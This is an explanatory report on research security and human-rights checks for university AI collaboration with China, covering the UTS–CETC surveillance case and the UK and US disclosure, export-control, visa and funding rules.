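# Research security and human-rights checks on academic AI collaboration with China

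## What are research security and human-rights due diligence?

Research security means the measures that governments, funders and universities take to try to stop a foreign state or its agents from taking, steering or misusing research. Human-rights due diligence is a continuing process in which an organisation finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm to people's rights that it causes, contributes to or is linked to. Both can apply when a university's staff want to work on artificial intelligence (AI) with colleagues in China. Research security covers what the project could do to the security of the university's own state, while human-rights due diligence covers what it could do to people anywhere, including in China.

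Governments disagree about how much of human-rights due diligence belongs within research security, so a research security check can cover more in the Netherlands than in the United States. The US Congress has not defined research security in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). The working definition comes from White House guidance and covers misappropriation of research that damages national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments. It does not mention harm to people in the partner's country. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) has two similar strands, the unwanted transfer of critical knowledge and malign influence on research, and a third on knowledge and technology used to suppress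 fundamental rights. The Dutch term, *kennisveiligheid* ("knowledge security"), also has an ethical part. *Knowledge security*, a guide from NWO-I, which runs the Dutch Research Council's institutes, includes under that heading any collaboration with researchers in countries whose governments do not sufficiently respect human rights.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which address companies, set out the standard form of human-rights due diligence. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, divides the process into four steps: assess actual and potential harm, act on the findings, track the response, and communicate about it. Partner screening, which means checking an institution or person against lists and open sources before agreeing to work with them, covers at most part of the first step.

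### One partnership, two questions

In April 2015 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) formed a research partnership with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. UTS academics took on five projects. Three were on high-speed wireless technology and one was on mapping algorithms for indoor robots. The fifth, which began in March 2018, developed algorithms to spot dangerous goods, terrorists and emergencies in public-security video.

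In May 2019 Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform pools data on residents, including their cars and electricity use, and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch used procurement notices to identify the platform's supplier, a wholly owned subsidiary of CETC.

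UTS (2019) reviewed the whole relationship and reported that staff had followed the rules, including Australia's defence trade controls, and had sent projects to the Department of Defence where the law required it. UTS also argued that the video project could not have contributed to the Xinjiang platform, because the platform was already in place before February 2018. The dates support that, but they don't rule out later use. UTS had little beyond CETC's assurance that the research had not gone into any other product, and it admitted that it found CETC's ownership and structure opaque. UTS's own risk assessment of the video project had identified risks, but not the ones that Human Rights Watch raised.

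The review recommended that UTS stop the video project because of "current concerns about potential future use". It called two of the wireless projects uncontroversial but recommended ending them early because the export-control assessment was taking too long. Export control addresses the risk that a better radio link might strengthen an army Australia could one day face. The concern about the video project was repression, since a better video classifier might be used against people in Kashgar without affecting Australia. That October, UTS announced that it had no plans for further work with CETC.

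### What a rule can check

The partner institution is the easiest thing to check, because governments can list institutions by name. The best-known list is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to be sent US-controlled items. But it is also easy to check the wrong name. The supplier in Xinjiang was a subsidiary, and one lesson UTS drew was to look harder at its partners' subsidiaries.

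Rules can also depend on who employs a visiting researcher, where she trained, and whether she belongs to a foreign government's talent recruitment programme. They can also depend on the research topic. The European Commission has named ten technology areas as critical to the EU's economic security, and AI was among the four it prioritised for risk assessment. But topic is an imprecise test for AI research. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, points out in *AI entanglements* that the same model can serve good and bad purposes, which makes red lines hard to draw.

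Funding is easier to trace. US funding agencies require applicants to disclose their other research support, including in-kind help such as laboratory space or students' labour. Disclosure is still incomplete, however. Only about half of the European-Chinese AI papers that MERICS collected disclosed a funder, and 80 percent of those that did had Chinese funding.

The last element is what is transferred, which may be data, code, hardware or know-how. Export control developed around shipped goods, a category that still covers chips and hard drives but not know-how. Anyone in China can read a published paper, as MERICS observes, but collaborators may also pass on a good deal of know-how while doing the research together, and customs officers can't see that exchange.

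Each regime examines some of these objects and neglects others. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American rules for federally funded basic and applied research mostly address researchers' relationships and behaviour, and address the content of the work only indirectly. The Council of the EU asks for a broader appraisal that covers the European institution's own weak points (such as dependence on a partner's money), the research field, the partner's country and the partner itself, including what it plans to do with the results. The choice matters because a check of names alone would flag a mathematician at a listed university who wants to co-write a theorem, but clear an unlisted start-up with police customers that wants help with gait recognition.

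### Law, funder's condition and advice

The checks universities face vary considerably in force. Export controls are laws, so they bind everyone they cover, whoever pays for the research. A university that ships a controlled item to an organisation on the Entity List without a licence breaks the law, even if the professor meant well. The list governs exports of items under US jurisdiction, so a listing does not by itself forbid a conversation or a joint paper.

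A funder's conditions apply to those who take its money. If an American researcher knowingly leaves a Chinese grant off a federal application, the agency can reject the application, suspend or end the award, cut off future funding, or refer the matter to law enforcement. Congress made this disclosure a legal requirement in January 2021, so it is both a law and a funding condition, but it doesn't apply to laboratories that never seek federal money.

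The EU's 2024 Recommendation is advice and binds nobody. ACA's *Adoption of Council recommendation on research security*, a notice from the Academic Cooperation Association in Brussels, calls it "void of binding provisions". When it proposed the text, the European Commission wrote of "grey zones", where cooperation may be lawful but still undesirable, either because it carries a security risk or because it is unethical. Most hard cases in AI probably fall in these zones. Advice also tends to become binding over time. The OECD's *Why research security is back on policy agendas* (2025) describes a move between 2019 and 2024 from awareness campaigns to formal instruments, and a government can make last year's guidance a condition of this year's grants without changing the wording.

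### Why China became the main case

The EU Council's Recommendation asks member states to be "country-agnostic" and to address risks wherever they come from. However, *European research security threats and responses* (2025), a study based on more than 85 interviews with policy makers, funders, university leaders and others, found that the countries it covered typically identify the same threat actors: China, Russia and Iran.

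Western universities do much more AI research with China than with the other two countries. MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers between 2017 and 2022 with at least one author in Europe and one in China, and British institutions contributed to about 47 percent of them. In 2021, papers with Chinese co-authors made up 21 percent of all British AI research, up from 11 percent in 2017. The United States has more joint publications with China than Britain does, with 64,325 between 2010 and 2021 in one database that MERICS cites. That is nearly three times the number that American authors wrote with British ones. These counts are several years old and give minor and major papers equal weight. Even so, a British university would lose a large part of its AI output if it stopped working with China, but not if it stopped working with Iran.

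Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of getting the armed forces, state defence companies, civilian firms and universities to share technology, people and resources. The Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* says it became national strategy in 2014, while The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* puts the formal launch in 2015. In January 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission to run it, headed by Xi Jinping.

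People in Washington have disagreed about the purpose of China's military-civil fusion policy. In May 2020 the Trump administration ordered officials to refuse or cancel visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in fusion, which the order defined as action to acquire and divert foreign technology. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, cited this as a misleading description of the kind that leads to flawed policy. The disagreement affects what universities should screen for. If fusion is mainly a way to take technology from abroad, they should look for visitors who take it. But if it is mainly a way to share technology within China, research can reach the military without theft, as when an honest professor in Xi'an publishes a joint result and a colleague with a defence contract builds on it.

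There is decent evidence that such contracts exist. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The old defence companies still led, but newer vendors and research institutions appeared to play an important part. The notices show who sells to the army, but not whether work with a foreign university improved the product. It is also unclear which civilian institutions should count as risky partners. Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's leading centres for AI, does important military AI research and trains army students, according to MERICS, which nevertheless left it out of its own list of risky partners.

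The human-rights case for these checks came from the policing of Xinjiang. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), described an alleged large-scale surveillance system across the region, developed in partnership with private technology companies. It concluded that the available documents "suggest key elements of a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance" directed at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. It cited Human Rights Watch on the police app, so the two sources are not independent on that point, although it also drew on leaked police files and on bulletins from the platform. WorldECR (2022) reported that China's government rejected the whole assessment as slander.

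By then, the US Commerce Department had already added 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight companies to its Entity List for their part in repression and high-technology surveillance, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The companies included the camera maker Hikvision and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. In *US government adds 28 Chinese entities associated with human rights violations*, the law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first use of the list against companies accused of abuses that did not otherwise involve US-controlled items. As a result, a compliance officer who checks the Entity List for security reasons now also sees some human-rights findings, but only those Washington chose to make.

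In August 2018 the director of the US National Institutes of Health warned universities about foreign influence on the research it funds. The Xinjiang listings followed in October 2019. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum set common rules for federally funded research. In 2024 the EU adopted its Recommendation, and the White House told large recipients of federal science money to run research security programmes. The OECD counted 12 countries with research security policies in 2018 and 41 in 2025, with 250 initiatives among them. The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026) has since reviewed research security in the EU.

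### Where AI safety research comes in

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems reliable and controllable, or to test and verify claims about them. For example, researchers might look for ways to make a model ignore its safeguards so that the developer can fix them, or work out how an outsider could confirm what a company reports about its model.

Some scientists want to do this with Chinese colleagues because China also builds powerful AI systems, and a failure in one country may affect others. MERICS reports the concern that increasingly capable systems could bring serious social and even existential risks unless safety work keeps pace, and adds that this work requires countries to cooperate. It saw China's presence at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 as an encouraging sign. Working together could also help governments verify any future agreement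 to limit what AI systems may do, because each government will trust a test more readily if its own scientists helped design it.

AI safety research is still subject to these checks. A study of how safeguards fail can also help someone break them, and serious testing may need access to code or computing hardware that is under export controls. Some of the most active Chinese groups in the field are state-backed, and some are on US control lists, so people can object to a safety project's partner even when nobody objects to its topic.

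## What must a British university do before working with a Chinese AI partner?

No British law bans joint AI research with Chinese universities, and no single approval covers it. A university's obligations depend on what the project sends abroad, whether anyone acquires rights in the results, who comes to Britain to work on it, and who pays. Many academics first learn about the subject through Trusted Research, a government advice programme. Its advice is not binding on its own, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, has written similar checks into its grant terms.

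### The Trusted Research guidance

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre publish the Trusted Research guidance. The programme's home page, NPSA's *Trusted Research*, has guides for academics, senior leaders and industry, a guide to countries and conferences, a collaboration checklist and an evaluation framework. According to the page, research collaborations between Britain and China grew by 34.7 percent from 2018 to 2021, while those between Britain and the United States grew by 8.2 percent.

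NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, published *Trusted Research Guidance for Academia* in 2019. Much of the guide is about access that a partner gets openly. It describes joint research as open to misuse by institutions in nations "whose democratic and ethical values are different from our own". Such a partner can work with leading experts and take home the results without hacking anyone.

CPNI's remedy was mainly to give academics questions to ask themselves. The University of Leeds' *Guidance on trusted research* includes two of them: whether the research's application raises ethical or moral concerns, and whether it could support activities in countries with different ethical standards. Queen Mary University of London's *Publicly available guidance for promoting compliance awareness* advises staff to consider whether a partner poses ethical or national security concerns, as well as its finances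 and the risk of fraud.

Universities can use the checklist to check a particular partner. The University of Glasgow's *Due Diligence Assessments* page links to it and starts with why the partner wants to work with the university. This includes whether the partner is a known contact or a cold caller, and whether the project fits what both sides have recently published. The page then covers the partner's country, including whether it is under British sanctions and whether its democratic and ethical values differ from Britain's. Glasgow suggests the Corruption Perceptions Index as one resource for this, but a country score can't distinguish a surveillance contractor from a mathematics department in the same city.

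The countries and conferences guide covers work and travel abroad. One of NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos*, which are based on real events, illustrates the risk. A British professor of advanced materials lectures at a foreign university. A science ministry official gets into the question session and asks for a private meeting. The professor agrees to advise the ministry on its research facilities for an initial £5,000, and later has to explain the trip to HM Revenue and Customs, which enforces export control. NPSA recommends travelling with a "clean" device and checking whether export control applies to a talk, even one given online from Britain. An AI researcher taking unpublished code to a seminar in Shanghai would need to make the same checks.

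Universities assess themselves with the evaluation framework, which the Ministry of Defence's *Defence research security* describes as a way to help them develop their research security practices. NPSA's *TR implementation roundtable exercises* include an example of mature practice, a model policy that defines formal and informal collaborations and sets out when staff must tell the university about one. All staff have to read the export-control guidance, and researchers take advice on partner checks from the research office or, in complex cases, from a government advice team.

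Another NPSA video addresses human rights most directly. In it, a postdoctoral researcher funded by a British police force works with a professor at an overseas university on AI that identifies crime and terrorism in CCTV footage. The researcher puts the work, including the force's bulk personal data, on a platform that the overseas university built. A newspaper then alleges that this university supplied its own country's police with AI that could put minority groups under wide surveillance.

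The story resembles the Australian video project with CETC, but NPSA draws different lessons from it, about data protection, export licences, investment law and funders' terms. The damage in the story is the British university's loss of reputation, data and money. NPSA tells researchers to keep checking their partners and to find out who ultimately benefits from the research. Those checks might well reveal a police contract, but NPSA doesn't tell researchers what to do about the people being filmed.

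*Managing risks in international research and innovation* (2022), a briefing from the universities' representative body, Universities UK, lists among its threats actors who turn their technological and military advantages "against their own people" and those who seek good publicity to gloss over systematic human rights violations. Some universities have added their own questions. Imperial College London asks whether a partner is "aligned to our values", and a committee there can recommend attaching conditions to a sensitive project or ending it. York St John University's *Research ethics and integrity* page asks staff to consider whether their research could violate human rights, and suggests searching the web for a partner's name together with "controversy", "military" or "security".

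The advice sets no threshold for any of these questions, so two universities could both follow it, find the same police contract, and reach opposite decisions.

### What funders require

UKRI's current grant terms require a university to carry out "appropriate due diligence" on its partners before any collaboration begins. The university must repeat the checks if the people or organisations involved change, or if the nature of the work or outside events alter the risk. For example, it must do so if a Chinese co-investigator leaves a university for a camera company halfway through a grant. UKRI has required grant holders to check their collaborators since 2021 and added two conditions on trusted research in April 2024, according to its *Trusted research and innovation*. It updated the terms again in October 2025.

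When a check reveals a risk, the university must have safeguards in place before the affected work starts or continues. UKRI must approve the safeguards if a new or increased risk materially affects the secure delivery of the research. Every grant agreement must also contain national security clauses, regardless of the technology or partners involved.

The checks must follow UKRI's principles on trusted research, which gives force to some of the softer questions. UKRI expects a university to find out who owns and governs a partner and whether it has formal ties to a foreign government's civilian or military agencies. The university should also know about local laws that let the authorities see project data without everyone's consent. UKRI adds that it is "important to understand" the democratic and ethical values of the partner's country. That is a weak demand, since a university could study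 China's legal system carefully and go ahead anyway. UKRI wants proportionate controls where government ties threaten the handling of the project's information or outputs, but it does not ask in the same passage what else the partner does for the police.

If a university breaks export control law or another security law listed in the grant terms, UKRI will suspend the grant immediately and may demand repayment. It can also suspend, end or recover a grant if the university fails to meet the grant's conditions. UKRI refuses to support new collaborative projects with Russia under a ministerial directive. It has no equivalent rule for China, so it leaves universities to check Chinese partners and manage the risk.

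Research England, the part of UKRI that gives English universities their general research funding, also updated its conditions on trusted research in August 2025.

Defence contracts impose tighter limits. The Ministry of Defence tells researchers on its contracts to think carefully about any international work that they, their laboratory or their faculty group do. They need its permission to involve other people, even when the research uses no classified material, and its written approval before they publicise anything. An AI group with a defence contract and a Chinese collaborator therefore has to satisfy the ministry about both, even if the two projects share no code.

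### Export control

Export control is the law most likely to apply to a joint AI project, because sending an email can count as an export. It covers goods, software and technology on the government's control lists, and can cover unlisted items when there are concerns about who will use them or what for. UKRI reminds universities that data and algorithms can be covered too. Exporting a controlled item without the right licence is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, according to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*.

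Under the guidance, researchers and their institutions must carry out due diligence before agreeing to any international collaboration. They should search the web, sanctions lists, news reports about military projects and the work of think tanks. They can ask the Export Control Joint Unit, the government's licensing office, about hard cases. Officials warn that some countries have an active policy of diverting advanced technology to their armed forces. China's military-civil fusion fits this description, though the officials name no country.

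Two exemptions matter most to academics. The first covers anything already in the public domain, such as a published paper or openly released code. An unpublished manuscript doesn't qualify. If it contains controlled technology, the author needs a licence to send it overseas, even for peer review, until it is published.

The other exemption is for basic scientific research, which the government defines as work done solely to add to knowledge, not to achieve a specific practical aim or solve a specific technical problem. A plan to publish in a peer-reviewed journal counts in the researcher's favour, and so does a low "technology readiness level", which measures how close an idea is to use. A theorem about why neural networks generalise would probably qualify, but a tool that stops a particular kind of model from leaking private data probably would not, because it has a practical aim. The tool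 needs the exemption only if its technology is on a control list, so failing the test doesn't by itself mean that a licence is necessary.

Both exemptions are weaker when the partner raises concerns. The government does not apply the basic research exemption where it has concerns about the end use, the end user or the destination. Imperial College London tells its staff that academic research has no blanket exemption and that the exemptions do not apply where end-use controls do. NPSA says a licence may be needed on military end-use grounds regardless of what is being transferred. If a Chinese partner has army contracts, its identity can therefore matter more than whether the algorithm is on a control list.

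The researcher's nationality doesn't matter under these rules. British law has no equivalent of the American "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A professor in Leeds can show controlled code to a Chinese colleague there without an export licence, provided the transfer takes place solely in Britain. If the colleague opens the files from Beijing, that may be an export.

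### Deals, visas and foreign influence

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine and block acquisitions that could harm national security. It applies to universities as well as companies, and the Ministry of Defence lists designs, software, source code and intellectual property among the university assets the Act can cover. According to NPSA, the government is more likely to examine deals in sensitive areas such as AI, and universities can voluntarily notify it of a deal to find out whether it wants to examine it.

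A joint paper is unlikely to involve an acquisition, but an exclusive licence to a company might. In one of the NPSA videos, a university spin-out gives the British subsidiary of a foreign technology firm exclusive rights to a wildlife-tracking drone. The inventor searches open sources and finds only civilian uses, but within about a year the parent company's home country produces a nearly identical military drone. NPSA advises tracing the whole ownership structure.

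Chinese investors accounted for fewer than 5 percent of notified acquisitions but a disproportionately high share of those that ministers called in for full review, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government's latest annual report. Their share of call-ins the year before was 32 percent. These figures cover the whole economy, and university deals may look different.

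The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires foreign researchers and postgraduates in certain subjects to get clearance from the Foreign Office before they apply for a British visa. It covers subjects in which knowledge could help someone develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* lists the EU, the United States, Japan and several other nationalities as exempt, and reports that most of those who need clearance come from China and India. It quotes a Professor Horrocks, who complained that computer science requires a certificate but statistics does not. That distinction is awkward for machine learning, which draws on both. A Chinese doctoral student who joins an AI laboratory in Edinburgh will probably need clearance, but the scheme does not cover her supervisor's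 co-author who stays in Beijing.

In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that ATAS applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025 and that officials process about 98 percent within 30 working days. The remaining 2 percent would be about 700 applications a year. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, described delays of up to six months. St Andrews makes no formal offer until the clearance arrives, so if the certificate is late, a student can miss the start of a course or a project can lose a key member of staff. When Chamberlain's office rang the Foreign Office helpline about one case, the person who answered said the department did not know what ATAS was.

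Few applicants are refused. According to figures released under freedom of information law, 1,104 of some 50,000 applicants were refused in 2022, or about 2 percent, up from 128 refusals in 2020. The 2022 total is well above the minister's figure for 2025, so the two may not count the same thing. The number of Chinese applicants refused is not public. In reply to a parliamentary question reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Foreign Office withheld its figures for Chinese applicants on national security grounds.

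The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is the least relevant to ordinary AI research. Its basic tier requires people to register political influence activities they carry out in Britain at the direction of a foreign power. An enhanced tier covers more activities, for states that ministers name. The Department for Education's *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference* (2026) listed Russia and Iran on that tier in February 2026. China was not on it, so a joint experiment did not need registration merely because the Chinese state ran the partner laboratory. The basic tier could still apply if a Chinese ministry directed a British professor to lobby for a change in AI law.

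### The Research Collaboration Advice Team

A university that can't work out how these rules fit together can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), a government unit that opened its advice service in March 2022. The UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026), a progress report from March 2026, lists 19 staff, including 13 advisers based in Birmingham, Cardiff, Edinburgh, London and Salford. The team had worked with over 155 institutions and recorded more than 3,800 engagements, which included managing over 500 cases. AI is one of the six research topics on which it advises most. The five most common issues include export control and the National Security and Investment Act, but two of the others are "Specific Queries" and "Other", so the list only partly shows what institutions need help with.

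Five hundred cases in four years is about ten a month, across all fields and countries. The MERICS count implies nearly 3,000 British-Chinese papers a year in AI alone. One case can cover many papers, and many papers raise no concern, but universities must still be deciding on most of these collaborations without consulting the team.

RCAT's advisers can explain which regulations apply to a partner or activity, discuss a specific case in confidence and suggest ways to reduce the risk, but the university makes its own decision. Their advice does not replace an export licence or an ATAS certificate, which other parts of government issue. Academics can't contact the team directly. Each institution communicates with it through a nominated contact, and the research office usually knows who that is.

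The Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT)'s remit is national security, and none of the three priorities in its progress report mentions human rights. If a university finds that a possible partner sells face recognition to police in Xinjiang, RCAT can help with security, but the university may have to look elsewhere for advice on whether the work would be wrong.

The government reports that universities felt more confident and had more formal policies in 2025 than in 2023. This is weak evidence that their checks have improved, because it comes from a survey in which institutions already working with RCAT assessed themselves.

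### MI5's briefings

In April 2024 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned 24 vice-chancellors that foreign states could target cutting-edge research to strengthen their armies and economies (BBC News, *Foreign states targeting UK universities, MI5 warns*). Ministers promised to consult on new protections, and Times Higher Education reported that one proposal was security vetting for academics with access to sensitive research. In October 2025 McCallum said the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats had risen by 35 percent. Topley cites this figure in *Why Trusted Research Matters Now* to persuade researchers at the University of Bath to take export control seriously, but it also covers spying on Parliament and infrastructure, with no separate number for universities.

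Leaders from over 70 universities attended the next briefing, in February 2026, which dealt largely with attempts to shape or censor research and teaching. The UK government's account, *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*, does not name any state. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* names China and Russia, and describes how Chinese agents used LinkedIn and offers of money to recruit academics and students.

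Alongside the briefing, the government announced a £3 million package that includes an Academic Interference Reporting Route, through which senior university leaders can take concerns directly to government and the security services. The Department for Education also issued new guidance and promised to consult universities on a proactive advisory service. In the guidance, the department defines interference as deceptive, corrupt or coercive, and treats open attempts by a foreign state to influence decisions as a normal part of international relations.

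These measures give universities more help but create no new duty to screen a research partner. They could be useful once a collaboration is under way. For example, if officials in Beijing threatened a Chinese student in Britain over a paper on censorship in language models, her university would now have a direct way to report it.

### Who pays for the checks

The government leaves most of the checking to universities, and some analysts think this is unfair. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, argues that universities have to manage a national security problem with ambiguous guidance and at their own expense. It calls on governments to say which fields are open to cooperation with China and which are restricted. It also wants security services to tell universities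 what they can't easily find out themselves, such as which students on Chinese state scholarships must report on their research. Under its proposals, governments would compensate universities if Beijing cut off students or joint projects for political reasons, provided that the universities had diversified their income and checked Chinese researchers for military links.

Naming fields for cooperation would help some academics more than others. In November 2025 the British government chose climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture for scientific cooperation with China. That should somewhat reassure an astronomer. AI is not on the list, but a model that finds tumours in scans is as much health research as AI research, so a machine-learning group would still need someone to review the particular project.

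The case for compensation rests on the fee income universities could lose. The RUSI commentary cites a *Financial Times* analysis that Chinese students' fees provided about 10 percent of the income of the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive universities, in 2023–24. That is a good measure of what Beijing could take away, and it may explain why a university would hesitate to offend a Chinese partner. It doesn't measure the cost of due diligence, for which the commentary gives no figure.

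The closest the government has come to an answer is a ministerial reply of 18 February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026). Baroness Smith of Malvern pointed to the same £3 million, which she said would strengthen support for universities and their access to expert advice on national security risks. She was answering a question about MI5's warning, not about compensation. Divided among the 70 universities at the briefing, the money would come to about £43,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one compliance officer for a year.

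## What do US rules require, and what would they forbid?

The United States has no general ban on joint AI research with Chinese universities. A professor in Pittsburgh can write a paper with colleagues at Tsinghua, and she will rarely need an export licence if they publish everything. If she takes federal money, she mainly has to tell the government about her foreign posts and funding. The *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed on 29 May, would stop universities from spending federal grants on work with Chinese state institutions unless an agency granted an exception. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026.

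The present system grew out of a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, senior US officials feared that American science was strengthening the Soviet military, and they called for tighter controls on scientific communication, including papers and face-to-face meetings. President Reagan mostly favored openness in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded basic and applied research should be widely available, and the government should classify research when national security requires secrecy. The Congressional Research Service finds that this framework has largely persisted.

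### Disclosure

In the last week of his first term, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), directing the agencies that fund research to standardise what they ask applicants to disclose. The White House published two common forms for these disclosures in February 2024, and agencies have been adopting them since.

On the first form, a biographical sketch, researchers list their academic and professional appointments, at home and abroad, paid or unpaid. On the second, they list current and pending support, including grants and in-kind support. For example, a professor's honorary chair at Zhejiang University belongs on the first form, and a visiting student in her laboratory whose salary Zhejiang pays belongs on the second. She has nothing to add to either list for a joint paper that brought her no post, money or other help.

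The researcher then certifies that the information is current, accurate and complete. A knowingly false certification can lead to prosecution for making false statements, or to a civil case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Universities can also be liable, because they submit the applications. In 2023 Stanford agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had left foreign funding off 16 grant proposals. A researcher who declares a Chinese grant has complied with the disclosure rule, but the agency may still object to what was disclosed.

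### Talent programmes and campus security

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars researchers on federal awards from belonging to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", and they must certify that they don't belong to one. Previously, they only had to disclose membership.

The definition has two parts. First, the researcher must receive something of value, such as pay, a title or laboratory space, in return for objectionable conduct or under objectionable terms. Congress listed several, including handing over intellectual property without authorisation, recruiting others into the programme, hiding the arrangement from the employer, and signing a contract that is almost impossible to leave. Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia), an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on a Defense Department list.

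Congress also protected ordinary scientific contact. Agencies may not use the ban to stop researchers from giving talks, publishing, joining open and reciprocal research projects, or advising foreign students, unless a listed institution or programme funds, organises or manages the activity. So the ban does not stop a professor from exchanging results with a group at Fudan University and publishing them jointly, provided Fudan is not on the list. It would cover her if Fudan paid her a second salary on condition that she hid it from her own university.

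The act also requires researchers on federal applications to take research security training. NSPM-33 requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support to run a research security programme. The White House's 2024 guidelines divide the programme into cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export-control training. These requirements mostly concern the university's own practices, so a university could meet all four without deciding whether a particular laboratory in Harbin is a suitable partner.

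### What agencies do with the information

Each funding agency judges the risk of a proposal for itself. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, announced a review process called TRUST in June 2024. Its reviewers check a researcher's current appointments and sources of support, any failure to disclose them, and whether the work has foreseeable national security applications. The last check is unusual in the American system because it concerns the research itself. NSF began with quantum research and planned to extend the process to the other key technologies in the CHIPS and Science Act, which include AI.

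The Defense Department funds much open university research and has stricter reviews. Since 2023 its programme offices have used a decision matrix that covers talent programmes, foreign funding, patents filed abroad and links to institutions on government lists. For each finding, the matrix indicates whether the office must reject the proposal, must require safeguards, should consider safeguards or can proceed without them. Safeguards may include extra training, more frequent reporting or a change of personnel. Recent ties generally count more than old ones. On 7 January 2026 the department issued a further memo on the security of fundamental research.

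These reviews can change researchers' behaviour even when they don't lead to a refusal. A young robotics researcher who expects to apply for Navy funding in three years has a reason to turn down a harmless invitation from Beijing today, although no rule requires her to.

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act also requires universities to tell the Education Department about gifts from and contracts with a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year. NSF separately asks the universities it funds about financial support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern. Both reports would include a large research contract with a Chinese technology company but not an unfunded collaboration between two professors. The Office of Management and Budget now wants grant-making agencies to weigh a university's Section 117 record when assessing it as an applicant, so a late gift report from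 the fundraising office could count against a computer scientist's proposal.

### Why an open project usually needs no licence

Under the deemed export rule, which has no British equivalent, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing someone a file or explaining it aloud can count as a release. The rule exempts US permanent residents and certain refugees, but it covers a doctoral student from Chengdu on a student visa, so sharing controlled technology with that student in a US laboratory counts as exporting it to China.

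The fundamental research exclusion exempts most university work from this. The Commerce Department's export regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The regulations do not apply to technology or software that arises from such research and that the researchers intend to publish. They can share it with the student from Chengdu before the paper comes out, and can send it to her former supervisor in China.

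The US exemption is broader than the British one for basic research because it depends on whether the research is open, so applied work can qualify. Openly published results also fall outside the regulations, even when the reader works at a university on the Entity List.

A project most often loses this protection through a clause in a contract. If the university agrees to let a sponsor veto publication or exclude foreign nationals, the work is no longer fundamental research. A short delay so that the sponsor can check for patentable ideas or its own confidential information does not remove the protection. Researchers can also give up the protection for any code or data they decide to keep private, since the exclusion covers only what they intend to publish.

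The exclusion covers a project's results but not the confidential information or equipment used to produce them. If a chip company lends a laboratory a confidential design for its experiments, the design remains controlled even though the resulting paper will be free to all. A group that sends an advanced processor to Shanghai may need a licence for it, even if the project is entirely open.

Research that loses the exclusion doesn't automatically need a licence. That depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the use. But the researcher has to find out whether it does, and mistakes can be serious. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a professor emeritus at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under the stricter law on military technology. He had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. An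 ordinary machine-learning group is in a very different position as long as it refuses secrecy clauses and publishes what it makes.

### The Wolf Amendment

The rules so far leave room for collaboration that is open and declared. The Wolf Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, is stricter. Since 2011, it has prohibited NASA and the White House science office from using their appropriations to collaborate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company without specific authorisation. Congress has renewed it as a rider on annual spending laws.

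NASA also applies the restriction to the scientists it funds, and it treats Chinese universities as covered. The restriction applies only to bilateral work, so a scientist on a NASA grant can still join a project with partners from several countries, including China. She can also work with a Chinese colleague if other funding pays for the work.

In 2013 NASA's Ames centre in California barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets outside the solar system under the amendment. Some astronomers announced a boycott, and Wolf himself objected that his law restricted dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, not with individuals. NASA reversed the decision. The officials at Ames had been more cautious than the law required, as agencies often are when a mistake could damage their standing with Congress.

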